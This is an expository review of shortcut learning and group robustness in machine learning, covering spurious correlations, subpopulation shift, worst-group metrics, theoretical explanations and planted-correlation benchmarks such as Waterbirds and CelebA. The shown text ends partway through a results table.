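# How opaque predictive models generalise when input correlations shift or groups are underrepresented

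## How predictive models are trained and how group errors are measured

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate an unknown one. The known facts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an online comment or the entries on a loan application. The estimate is usually a probability, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or that a borrower will default. Developers usually collect past cases with known outcomes and have a computer search for the rule that fits them best. A model with a good average score can still fail when a pattern in those past cases stops holding, or when it is used on kinds of people who were scarce among them.

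*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a common example, a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A model that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" does well on that collection but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

### Opaque and readable models

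A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to prediction. According to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a model can be opaque because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network, which passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, is usually too complicated even for the people who built it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance that a person will be arrested again, is opaque because it is proprietary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the tool's documentation indicates it is not too complex to follow. The same paper cites Burrell (2016) for a further source of opacity, which is that many people lack the technical training to follow a model that a specialist could follow.

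The remedy depends on why a model is opaque. Publishing the formula would end secrecy but would not reduce complexity. For an outside tester without access to the formula, the two kinds of opacity are much the same, since the tester can only feed in cases and look at the answers.

A readable model is one whose full rule a person can inspect, such as a short scoring table, or an additive model that has one curve per input and adds up the curves' heights at the input values. A readable model can still contain a bad pattern. For example, a scoring table could give three points towards "cow" for a green background, but anyone who read the table would see it.

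### Average training

The standard way to choose the rule is average training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation. The developer has n past cases. Case i has inputs xᵢ and a known outcome yᵢ. A candidate rule f gives the prediction f(xᵢ), and a loss function ℓ puts a penalty on the gap between prediction and outcome. The simplest penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; in practice developers mostly use a smooth penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The chosen rule, in the notation of *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), is

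f̂ = argmin over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training means choosing, from all the rules this type of model can express, the one with the lowest mean penalty over the training cases.

Training minimises the average loss over all n cases, and the formula does not depend on what kind of case produced an error. If group g has n_g cases and a mean loss of L_g, the average loss equals the sum of (n_g/n) × L_g over all groups, so a group with 5% of the cases carries 5% of the weight. This weighting is one reason why training on average loss tends to favour shortcuts.

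Average training also assumes that training and test cases come from strictly the same distribution, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* notes. When that assumption holds and the user cares only about the average, a low mean loss is a sensible aim.

### What a random held-out test can and cannot reveal

Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of the data and later test the finished model on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that the mean loss on these held-out cases, the empirical error, is an estimate of the expected error, which is the mean loss over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. For the estimate to be valid, the held-out cases must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

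A test that meets those conditions exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, because memorised answers do not help with new ones. It also allows a fair ranking of several models on the same problem.

A random held-out set cannot separate two rules that give the same answers on data from its source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem of sorting stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A rule can sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels. All three rules pass on a random held-out set because its pictures follow the same pattern. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs out-of-distribution pictures, meaning pictures from a different source, with stars in the moons'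 corners or at other sizes. Position here is an example of a shortcut, which is an input, or a pattern of inputs, that a model uses because of a link with the correct answer that need not hold elsewhere.

Random splitting can also destroy useful evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discarded information about which patterns stay the same from writer to writer, which they could have preserved by keeping some writers only for testing.

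In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same population as its training data, from external validation, which tests it on patients from another place, period or setting. Testing on a random split of the data is a form of internal validation.

### Groups and spurious correlations

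A group is a subset of cases that share an attribute (such as the background of a photograph, a patient's age band or a hospital), or that share both an attribute and the true outcome. With two animals and two backgrounds, the second definition gives four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2020) defines groups in this second way. Suppose 95 of every 100 pictures on sand show camels. The rule "sand means camel" is 95% accurate on sand pictures overall but 0% accurate on cows on sand, and grouping by background alone would miss that failure.

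A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the outcome that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. This definition follows Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it did in the past. Others define the term by causation, including the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), which applies it to variables that go together without a causal relation. The two definitions can disagree. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tidal range and brightness at night. The moon's phase drives both, so neither causes the other, but one is a useful predictor of the other. For someone worried about failures in use, whether a correlation will hold seems more relevant than whether it is causal. The paper also observes that the link between cows and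 grass may be real but not the one the developer meant the model to use.

### Kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases the model is used on. Shifts are usually classified by factoring the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y, either as P(x)·P(y given x) or as P(y)·P(x given y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes. A fourth kind is a change in each group's share of the cases.

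| What changes | Usual name | In symbols | With cows and camels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs alone | Covariate shift | P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays | More pictures come from dusk, but each picture keeps its right answer |
| How often each outcome occurs | Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays | Nine animals in ten are now camels, and both animals look as before |
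| Group shares | Subpopulation shift | P(g) changes, P(x given g) stays | More cows stand on sand, and each of the four groups looks as before |
| The link between inputs and outcome | Concept shift | P(y given x) changes, P(x) stays | The user now counts only adult females as cows, so a picture of a bull gets a new right answer |

Real data seldom fit the first two rows neatly. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a patient record containing age, sex and symptoms. Covariate shift suits inputs that cause the outcome, but symptoms do not cause the disease. Label shift suits an outcome that causes the inputs, but the disease does not cause age or sex. The paper proposes a form of subpopulation shift in which each group is a combination of demographic group and disease status. The pattern of symptoms within each combination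 stays fixed, while the combinations' shares of the population can vary.

A change in how common different outcomes are can change the best answer for an individual case. For example, a blurred animal on sand might have an outline that is four times as common among cows on sand as among camels on sand. If the training pictures on sand show 5 cows for every 95 camels, the odds of a cow are 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21. This is a probability of 17%, so "camel" is the better answer. On a coast where cows and camels are equally common on sand, the odds are 4 and the probability is 80%, so "cow" is the better answer. The outline is as good a clue as before, but sand is less strongly associated with camels. This is a correlation shift, a change in how inputs are associated with each other or with the outcome.

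In the extreme case, a group is absent from the training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalisation in *WILDS* and treat it separately, as when a developer trains a model on some hospitals and tests it on another. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because a group may appear in the training data at a very low frequency.

### A correlation that changes and a group with too few cases

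*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists spurious correlation and attribute imbalance as different basic types of problem, though people often treat them as one. It also notes that real datasets often contain several types at once.

A misleading correlation and a shortage of examples can each occur without the other. If 5% of a million photographs have the reversed background, a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the model has 50,000 reversed pictures to train on. That is hardly a shortage, yet background and animal remain strongly correlated. In a second set of 1,000 photographs, 50 were taken at night, 25 of cows and 25 of camels, and the daytime pictures are also split equally. Darkness is not correlated with the animal here, but the model may still do badly at night because it has only 50 examples of what animals look like in the dark. Collecting ten times as many pictures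 in the same way would ease that shortage by providing 500 night scenes, but it would not weaken the correlation between background and animal in the first set.

The two problems coincide when the scarce group is the very group in which the correlation fails. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) has a compact formula for this. Code the animal as Y = +1 or −1 and the background as S = +1 or −1, with both animals equally common. In a share ρ of the cases the background matches the animal (S = Y), and in the remaining 1 − ρ it is reversed (S = −Y). The product S·Y is then +1 with probability ρ and −1 otherwise, so the correlation between background and animal is

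ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

The correlation between background and animal is zero when matching and reversed pictures are equally common, and 0.9 when 95% of the pictures match. In this example, saying that the reversed group has only 5% of the cases is equivalent to saying that background and animal correlate at 0.9, so any change in the group's share also changes the correlation.

Scarcity can also lead to a spurious correlation when most of a class's few examples come from one source. If nine of the ten camels in an image collection come from one zoo, the zoo's fence is almost as good a clue as the hump. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studies this problem using a dataset of tissue slides, constructed so that one hospital supplies 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common one.

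### Measuring errors by group

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where it does worst. Take 1,000 test photographs, 950 with the usual background and 50 with the reversed one, and suppose the model is right on 97% of the 950 and on 40% of the 50. The average is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%

or about 94%, while worst-group accuracy is 40%. The small group supplies a twentieth of the pictures and slightly more than half of the errors. Even if the model got every one of those 50 pictures wrong, the average would still be about 92%.

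Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If half the pictures had the reversed background, the same model would score 68.5%. Sagawa and colleagues note that the highest expected loss over all possible mixes of a set of groups equals the loss of the worst group. In this example, accuracy therefore cannot fall below 40% however the two groups are mixed, provided the pictures within each group stay the same. This guarantee does not cover unmeasured groups. The 40% figure also needs a confidence interval, because with 50 cases in the group, each picture changes the group's accuracy by two points.

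Accuracy is also misleading when the outcome is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a condition that affects one in 100 patients screened. A model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but clinically worthless. Evaluators therefore count each kind of error separately, which requires a threshold, the probability at which the user acts. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, often with a threshold of 10%. A patient with a benign tumour who scores above the threshold is a false positive. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who do not have the condition. In a bail decision, it would be the share marked as high risk among people who would not have been arrested again. Two groups can have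 equal accuracy but very different false positive rates if the model's mistakes are mostly false positives in one group and mostly missed cases in the other.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An overall AUROC can come entirely from differences between groups. Suppose 90 of 100 patients at one hospital have a disease and 10 of 100 at another, and a model scores patients only by hospital. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90 over all 200 patients but 0.5 within either hospital.

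AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A model can also be calibrated on average but not within groups. If two groups of equal size have true rates of 10% and 30%, a model that gives everyone 20% matches the overall rate but overestimates risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second.

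The measures also respond differently to a shift. When only the frequency of the outcome changes, calibration gets worse, but AUROC and the false positive rate stay the same because they depend on how scores are distributed among people with the condition and among people without it. For example, a model with accurate probabilities in a clinic where half the patients are ill will overstate the risk in a clinic where a tenth are ill, even though its AUROC is the same in both.

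## Theory of why average training fails on changed correlations and rare cases

Average training can fail when correlations change, even if it has unlimited data and finds the rule with the lowest possible average error on that data. An example with two cues shows why.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using only the animal's outline and the background. The outline indicates the right animal in 85% of pictures, in training and everywhere else, while the background does so in 95% of the training pictures. For a given animal the two cues are independent, so a misleading outline is no more likely when the background is misleading too.

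Because of this independence, a model can add up the evidence from the two cues as log-odds. A cue that is right with probability q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) in favour of the animal it points to:

outline: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

background: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

If both cues point to "cow", the total is 4.68, a probability of 99.1%. If they disagree, the background outweighs the outline by 1.21, a probability of 77% for the background's answer. The rule with the lowest mean error therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, and the outline affects only the predicted probability. This rule is right on 95% of the training pictures but wrong on every picture with a reversed background, although the outline alone would give the right answer for 85% of those.

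Now suppose the model is used where both animals are equally common on both backgrounds. The background is uninformative there, so accuracy falls to 50%, compared with 85% for a rule that used only the outline. The model is also overconfident when the cues disagree, because it still assigns a 77% probability to the background's answer, which is now right only 15% of the time.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the correlation stays just as strong and the best rule stays the same. If reversed backgrounds made up more than 15% of the training set, the background would be right less often than the outline, and the best rule would follow the outline instead.

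*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the outcome beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in use. The background meets this definition where it becomes uninformative. It would not meet it in a place where most backgrounds were reversed, because a cue that is usually wrong is still informative. Other papers define shortcuts differently, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition.

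### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

In the two-cue example, the background supplies information that the outline lacks, so training for average accuracy favours using it. But models often use the background even when the stable cue is enough by itself, as when an animal can always be identified by its shape, and this explanation doesn't cover those cases.

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models learn to rely on shortcuts, using tasks designed to be as easy as possible. The stable inputs determine the outcome perfectly and have the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut has only two values in training, is independent of the stable inputs for a given outcome, and reaches the model as a separate input. The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and choose an answer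 by the sign of the total. Even so, the paper shows two ways in which training leads these models to rely on the shortcut.

They call one of them geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the two classes of training cases. Equivalently, it is the rule with the smallest weights that still give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On handwritten digits, they found that these weights have to grow with the number of training cases. They did not prove why, but suspect that larger sets contain more hard cases.

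A classifier can meet the requirement using the stable inputs alone, which takes weights large enough to separate the whole training set. Or it can put some weight on the shortcut, which takes care of the majority, and use the stable inputs to separate only the few cases in which the shortcut is wrong. The second way needs smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut. Let r be the size of the stable weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all cases. With the shortcut coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

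1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

For example, if r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a majority case's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a case with a score of 1. If the minority needs weights as large as the whole set does, r is 1 and w cannot be above zero.

Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the mean loss. At the start, all cases have about the same loss and so the same influence. If the shortcut matches the outcome in a share p of cases, the first step moves its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, the correlation between shortcut and outcome. Later steps reduce the shortcut's share of the score, but the corrections are small because the losses are already small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in data without geometric skew,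 the shortcut's contribution relative to that of the stable inputs shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, halving the relative contribution reached after 1,000 units of training time requires training to 1,000,000 units. Their upper bound is also proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the shortcut matches the outcome, so a stronger correlation can leave the shortcut with a larger contribution.

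To separate the two effects in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced image set and then copied its majority pictures until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Copies do not change the geometry, since they add no new points to separate. Networks trained on the set with copies still relied more on the shortcut, which is good evidence that statistical skew is not confined to linear models. The theorems cover only linear models on the easy tasks. Such a model does not rely on the shortcut if its training data has neither skew.

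### Simplicity bias

Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. A cue with a single cut-off between the classes needs one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

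In one experiment, a simple cue was enough to reach 95% accuracy, and each of many seven-band cues was enough to reach 100%. Networks trained on all the cues scored about 95% on new data from the same source. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the simple cue was scrambled, so they were not using the seven-band cues. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100%, so the seven-band cues were not too hard to learn.

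In this experiment, the training procedure did not find an available rule with lower average error than the one it learned. The two-cue example differs because the shortcut there gives the lowest possible average error, so the fault lies in the objective.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. When the d inputs include one simple cue and one three-band cue, both perfectly predictive, the network learns a weight on the simple cue roughly √d times larger than the weight on the three-band cue. The proof assumes a particular random initialisation, a particular loss and a training set whose size grows at least as fast as d². All of the study's data were artificial or spliced together, and applying the result to real failures assumes that real shortcuts are usually the simpler cues. That seems plausible for backgrounds and colours, but Shah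 and colleagues did not test it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks of this type, which earlier work had not done.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a theorem on how a shortcut competes with a harder pattern throughout the training of a two-layer network. In the harder pattern, the outcome is +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither input alone is correlated with the outcome, so the network can learn little from them in the early training steps. A third input, the shortcut, equals the outcome in all but a share λ of cases.

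The shortcut's weight grows exponentially almost from the start of training. Once the network classifies the majority with confidence, those cases contribute very little loss, so the true pattern's weight almost stops growing. When there is enough data to learn the true pattern without the shortcut present, accuracy provably approaches 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority as the number of inputs grows.

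The proof requires the minority share λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, which is an extreme case. For a fixed λ the authors have simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron, and these are more encouraging. The true pattern eventually overtakes the shortcut, growing at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so learning is about three times as slow with the smaller minority. Longer training can help in this setting because the true pattern is perfectly predictive, unlike the outline in the two-cue example. But in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons even after it had learned the true pattern.

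Training settings may matter as much as the data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on shortcuts, across many datasets and network types. They link this to confident wrong predictions on cases where the shortcut fails. The evidence is mainly experimental, and no theorem yet gives the right learning rate for a given dataset.

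### How large models memorise the minority

An overparameterised model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit every training case. Such models usually have better average accuracy on new cases than smaller models. But Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that they can have worse accuracy in the worst group, even though training gave every group the same total weight. The effect appeared with images of birds and faces and with artificial data.

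The artificial data had 3,000 cases, 90% of them in the majority, and the shortcut was much less noisy than the stable inputs. The best small model had an error of 28.5% in its worst group. Large models had about 55%, despite making no errors in training and having a lower average error on new cases. They had memorised the minority, fitting each case through its accidental details. The largest models did best in the worst group too when the majority and the minority were equally large, or when noise replaced the shortcut.

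Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few cases as possible. As a rough illustration, a large model that follows the background in the two-cue example has to memorise the 5% of training pictures in which the background is wrong, while one that follows the outline has to memorise 15%. Both then fit the training set perfectly, but training would favour the background model because it memorises less, and that model fails on new pictures with reversed backgrounds.

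Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for linear models with many pure-noise inputs, which the model can use to fit one training case without affecting its answers on others. The squared size of the weights the model needs grows with the number of minority cases if it uses the shortcut, and with the number of all cases if it uses the stable input. Training ends at the solution with the smallest weights, so the model uses the shortcut when the minority is small enough. Counting minority cases more heavily in training does not change this, because once a linear model can fit every case, weighted and unweighted training both lead to the max-margin classifier. Their theorem assumes a very small minority, at most one case in 2,001, and a shortcut with very little noise, but the simulations suggest that the effect appears under much milder conditions.

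### Error curves for small groups

A group can also have high error when no correlation misleads the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error of each group into three parts, where "expected" means averaged over many training sets that the developer might have drawn:

group error = noise + bias + variance

| Part | Definition | Example with pictures taken at night | What reduces it |
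|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error that remains even with the best possible rule for the available inputs | Darkness hides the outline | New inputs, such as a heat image |
| Bias | Gap between the best possible rule and the model's typical prediction | The type of model is too rigid to fit both day and night | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | Differences between models trained on different samples | With only 50 night pictures, much depends on which 50 they are | More night pictures |

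When the loss counts mistakes, variance lowers the expected error on cases where the typical prediction is wrong, because an unstable model sometimes gets the right answer by luck.

If two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error in both unless the developer adds information or accepts extra bias or variance. A developer can equalise the errors by making the model worse for the better-served group, but Chen and colleagues argue that in medicine or criminal justice it is often better to pay for more data. In practice, it is difficult to tell whether noise, bias or variance contributes most to the error. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on random resamples, but noise and bias are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Comparing two models on the same group is easier because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

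Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the training set. If n_g is the number of training cases from group g and n is the total, then

error in group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term shrinks only with more cases from the group itself, the second shrinks with more cases from any group, and the third stays the same however much data there is. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the other groups' data don't help and τ_g is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the prediction, σ_g is zero. Many problems lie between these two, such as fitting a linear model in which all groups have the same slopes but each has its own starting level. Data from every group help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own cases help to estimate its starting level.

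The results differed considerably when the formula was fitted to five datasets. When images of animals and vehicles were sorted by whether they move through air or over land, almost all the improvement came from a group's own cases. The exponent p for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal images would cut the error to about a third. For book reviews, course records and census incomes, the total number of cases mattered more. For images of skin lesions, data from younger patients did little to improve predictions for patients aged 55 and over, but data from the older patients helped with the younger ones.

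If the groups have equal constants and exponents, the formula also implies that the training set with the lowest average error contains a larger share of a small group than the population does. With p = 1 and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the best share is √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%. This is because an extra case teaches the model more about a group it has rarely seen. Under these assumptions, even a developer who cares only about average error would want to oversample small groups.

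The fitted numbers are too unstable to use for choosing the mix of a training set. Rolf and colleagues used each of ten small pilot samples to plan a new training set of 40,000 book reviews. The recommended share for one of the two genres ranged from almost zero to 82%.

More recent work shows that some groups gain nothing from better representation. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group predicted which groups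 would benefit.

Their explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns each input before its final step. If cases with the same outcome have similar representations in both groups, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. The authors measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε for each outcome, then two models that share the representation, but whose final steps come from training sets with different group shares, satisfy

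change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and an overall change of one percentage point, the group's accuracy can differ by at most five points.

The theorem assumes that the representation stays fixed. It guarantees that shares matter little when the distance is small, but does not prove that they matter a lot when it is large. In the experiments, shares did matter more when the distance was larger, even when Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks. In two large pretrained radiology models, balancing the data by type of image raised mean group accuracy by about three points, while balancing by gender or race did little. The authors warn that such a finding applies only to the coarse groups they used, and that people could misuse it to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups.

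*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can cause higher error for a group even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, simply because that group's cases are more complex for the model than those of other groups.

### Why rare cases can require memorising

An error curve assumes that a group has enough training cases to fit a trend. Many kinds of case appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model has to memorise such cases to come close to the best possible accuracy. He defined memorisation of case i as

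P(model gets case i right when trained with it) − P(model gets case i right when trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the case right only because it was in the training set.

Feldman's argument rests on the long tail in image and text data. A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, for example particular species seen from particular angles, and most of these are rare. If a training set of n pictures contains exactly one picture from some subpopulation, that subpopulation may make up about one in n of all pictures, in which case memorising the picture's label will help with others like it. Or the subpopulation may be so rare that it will almost never appear again, in which case memorising the label is useless but does little harm. One picture is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise the label in both.

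When an algorithm does not fit cases that are the only ones of their type in the sample, its error rises by an amount that depends on how much of the data lies in subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the sample size. Feldman calculated this increase for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the i-th most common of 50,000 types has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the cases are the only ones of their type. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error about seven percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

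The result assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare type's answer from the other data and does not know in advance how common each type is. It also assumes that the learner's answer on one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the rest. This last assumption explains how memorising can be useful in Feldman's model but harmful in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. In the theorem about large models, the model fits a minority case through noise that no other case shares, so fitting it does not help the model predict new minority cases.

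Any limit on memorisation therefore lowers accuracy, and may lower it more for rare groups. Differential privacy imposes such a limit by restricting how much any single training case can influence the model. Feldman cites work in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, but on the more uniform handwritten digits only from 99.2% to 98%. This fits the theory, but two datasets that differ in many ways are weak evidence.

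Later work has mostly extended the argument. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a second proof, based on information theory. It also cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising may also help by letting a model combine rare features it has memorised separately.

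### Underspecification

Training data do not always determine which cue a model will use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They retrained models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. The held-out scores were about equal, but the models behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way.

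A small linear model shows how random starting weights can decide which of two cues a model follows. Suppose that outline and background agree in every training picture, and both are coded as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The model's score is a × outline + b × background. Since the two inputs are always equal in training, only the sum a + b affects the loss, and plain gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step. The difference a − b therefore keeps its random starting value. On a picture in which the cues disagree, the score is (a − b) × outline, so the model follows the outline if a started larger than b, and the background otherwise. Over many seeds, about half of the models would follow each cue, and all of them would have the same accuracy on a random held-out set.

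Skews and simplicity bias push every retrained model towards the same shortcut, so a developer who finds the fault in one model can expect it in the next. With underspecification, a model can pass a stress test that its successor fails, even when both are trained with the same code and data. A stress test of one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, and developers need to repeat it whenever they retrain.

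## Experiments that plant a misleading correlation in the data

The theorems on shortcuts mostly cover simple models or extreme settings. To test whether ordinary networks take the same shortcuts, researchers build datasets in which they control how strongly a misleading attribute correlates with the right answer.

The experimenter chooses a label to predict and an attribute that has no bearing on it, such as the scenery behind a bird. In the training set, the attribute matches the label in a fixed share of cases, often 95%. The test set contains every combination of label and attribute, with enough cases of each to measure accuracy on them separately. A model that relies on the attribute will be less accurate on the combinations where attribute and label don't match, while one that ignores it should be about equally accurate on all of them.

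The main strength of this design is that the experimenter knows the cause of a failure. If the pictures with reversed backgrounds differ from the others only in the background, then the background explains the errors. When a model fails at a second hospital, the cause is harder to identify, because the patients may differ from those at the first in age, illness and the machines that scanned them. But the reversed cases in planted data are also scarce, so the experimenter cannot tell from a single experiment how much of the error comes from the correlation and how much from the scarcity.

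### Construction of the four main datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, so the set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, which means waterbirds are also underrepresented as a class. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on each background.

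CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the misleading attribute is gender. The correlation was already in the photographs rather than planted by experimenters. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Experimenters have less control with CelebA than with Waterbirds, because portraits of men and women differ in many ways besides gender, such as hair length.

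Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one part of the training set and 80% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

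The set-up described in *Fishr* (2021) implies 50,000 training images. If the two parts are equally large, the colour is misleading in about 7,500 of them, so such examples are not scarce. The task is hard because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, as the background did in the two-cue example.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset for studying two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in the centre, another object to its right and a background. The background may be an alley or a forest road, for example, and the object a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. Both therefore match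 in 90.25% of pictures and neither matches in 0.25%, which is only ten of the 4,000 pictures of each type of car. In the test set, all eight combinations of car type, background type and object type are equally common.

### Results of average training

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "no" and "never" for contradictions, so these words became a misleading cue. In the smallest group, the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

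| Dataset | Training cases | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
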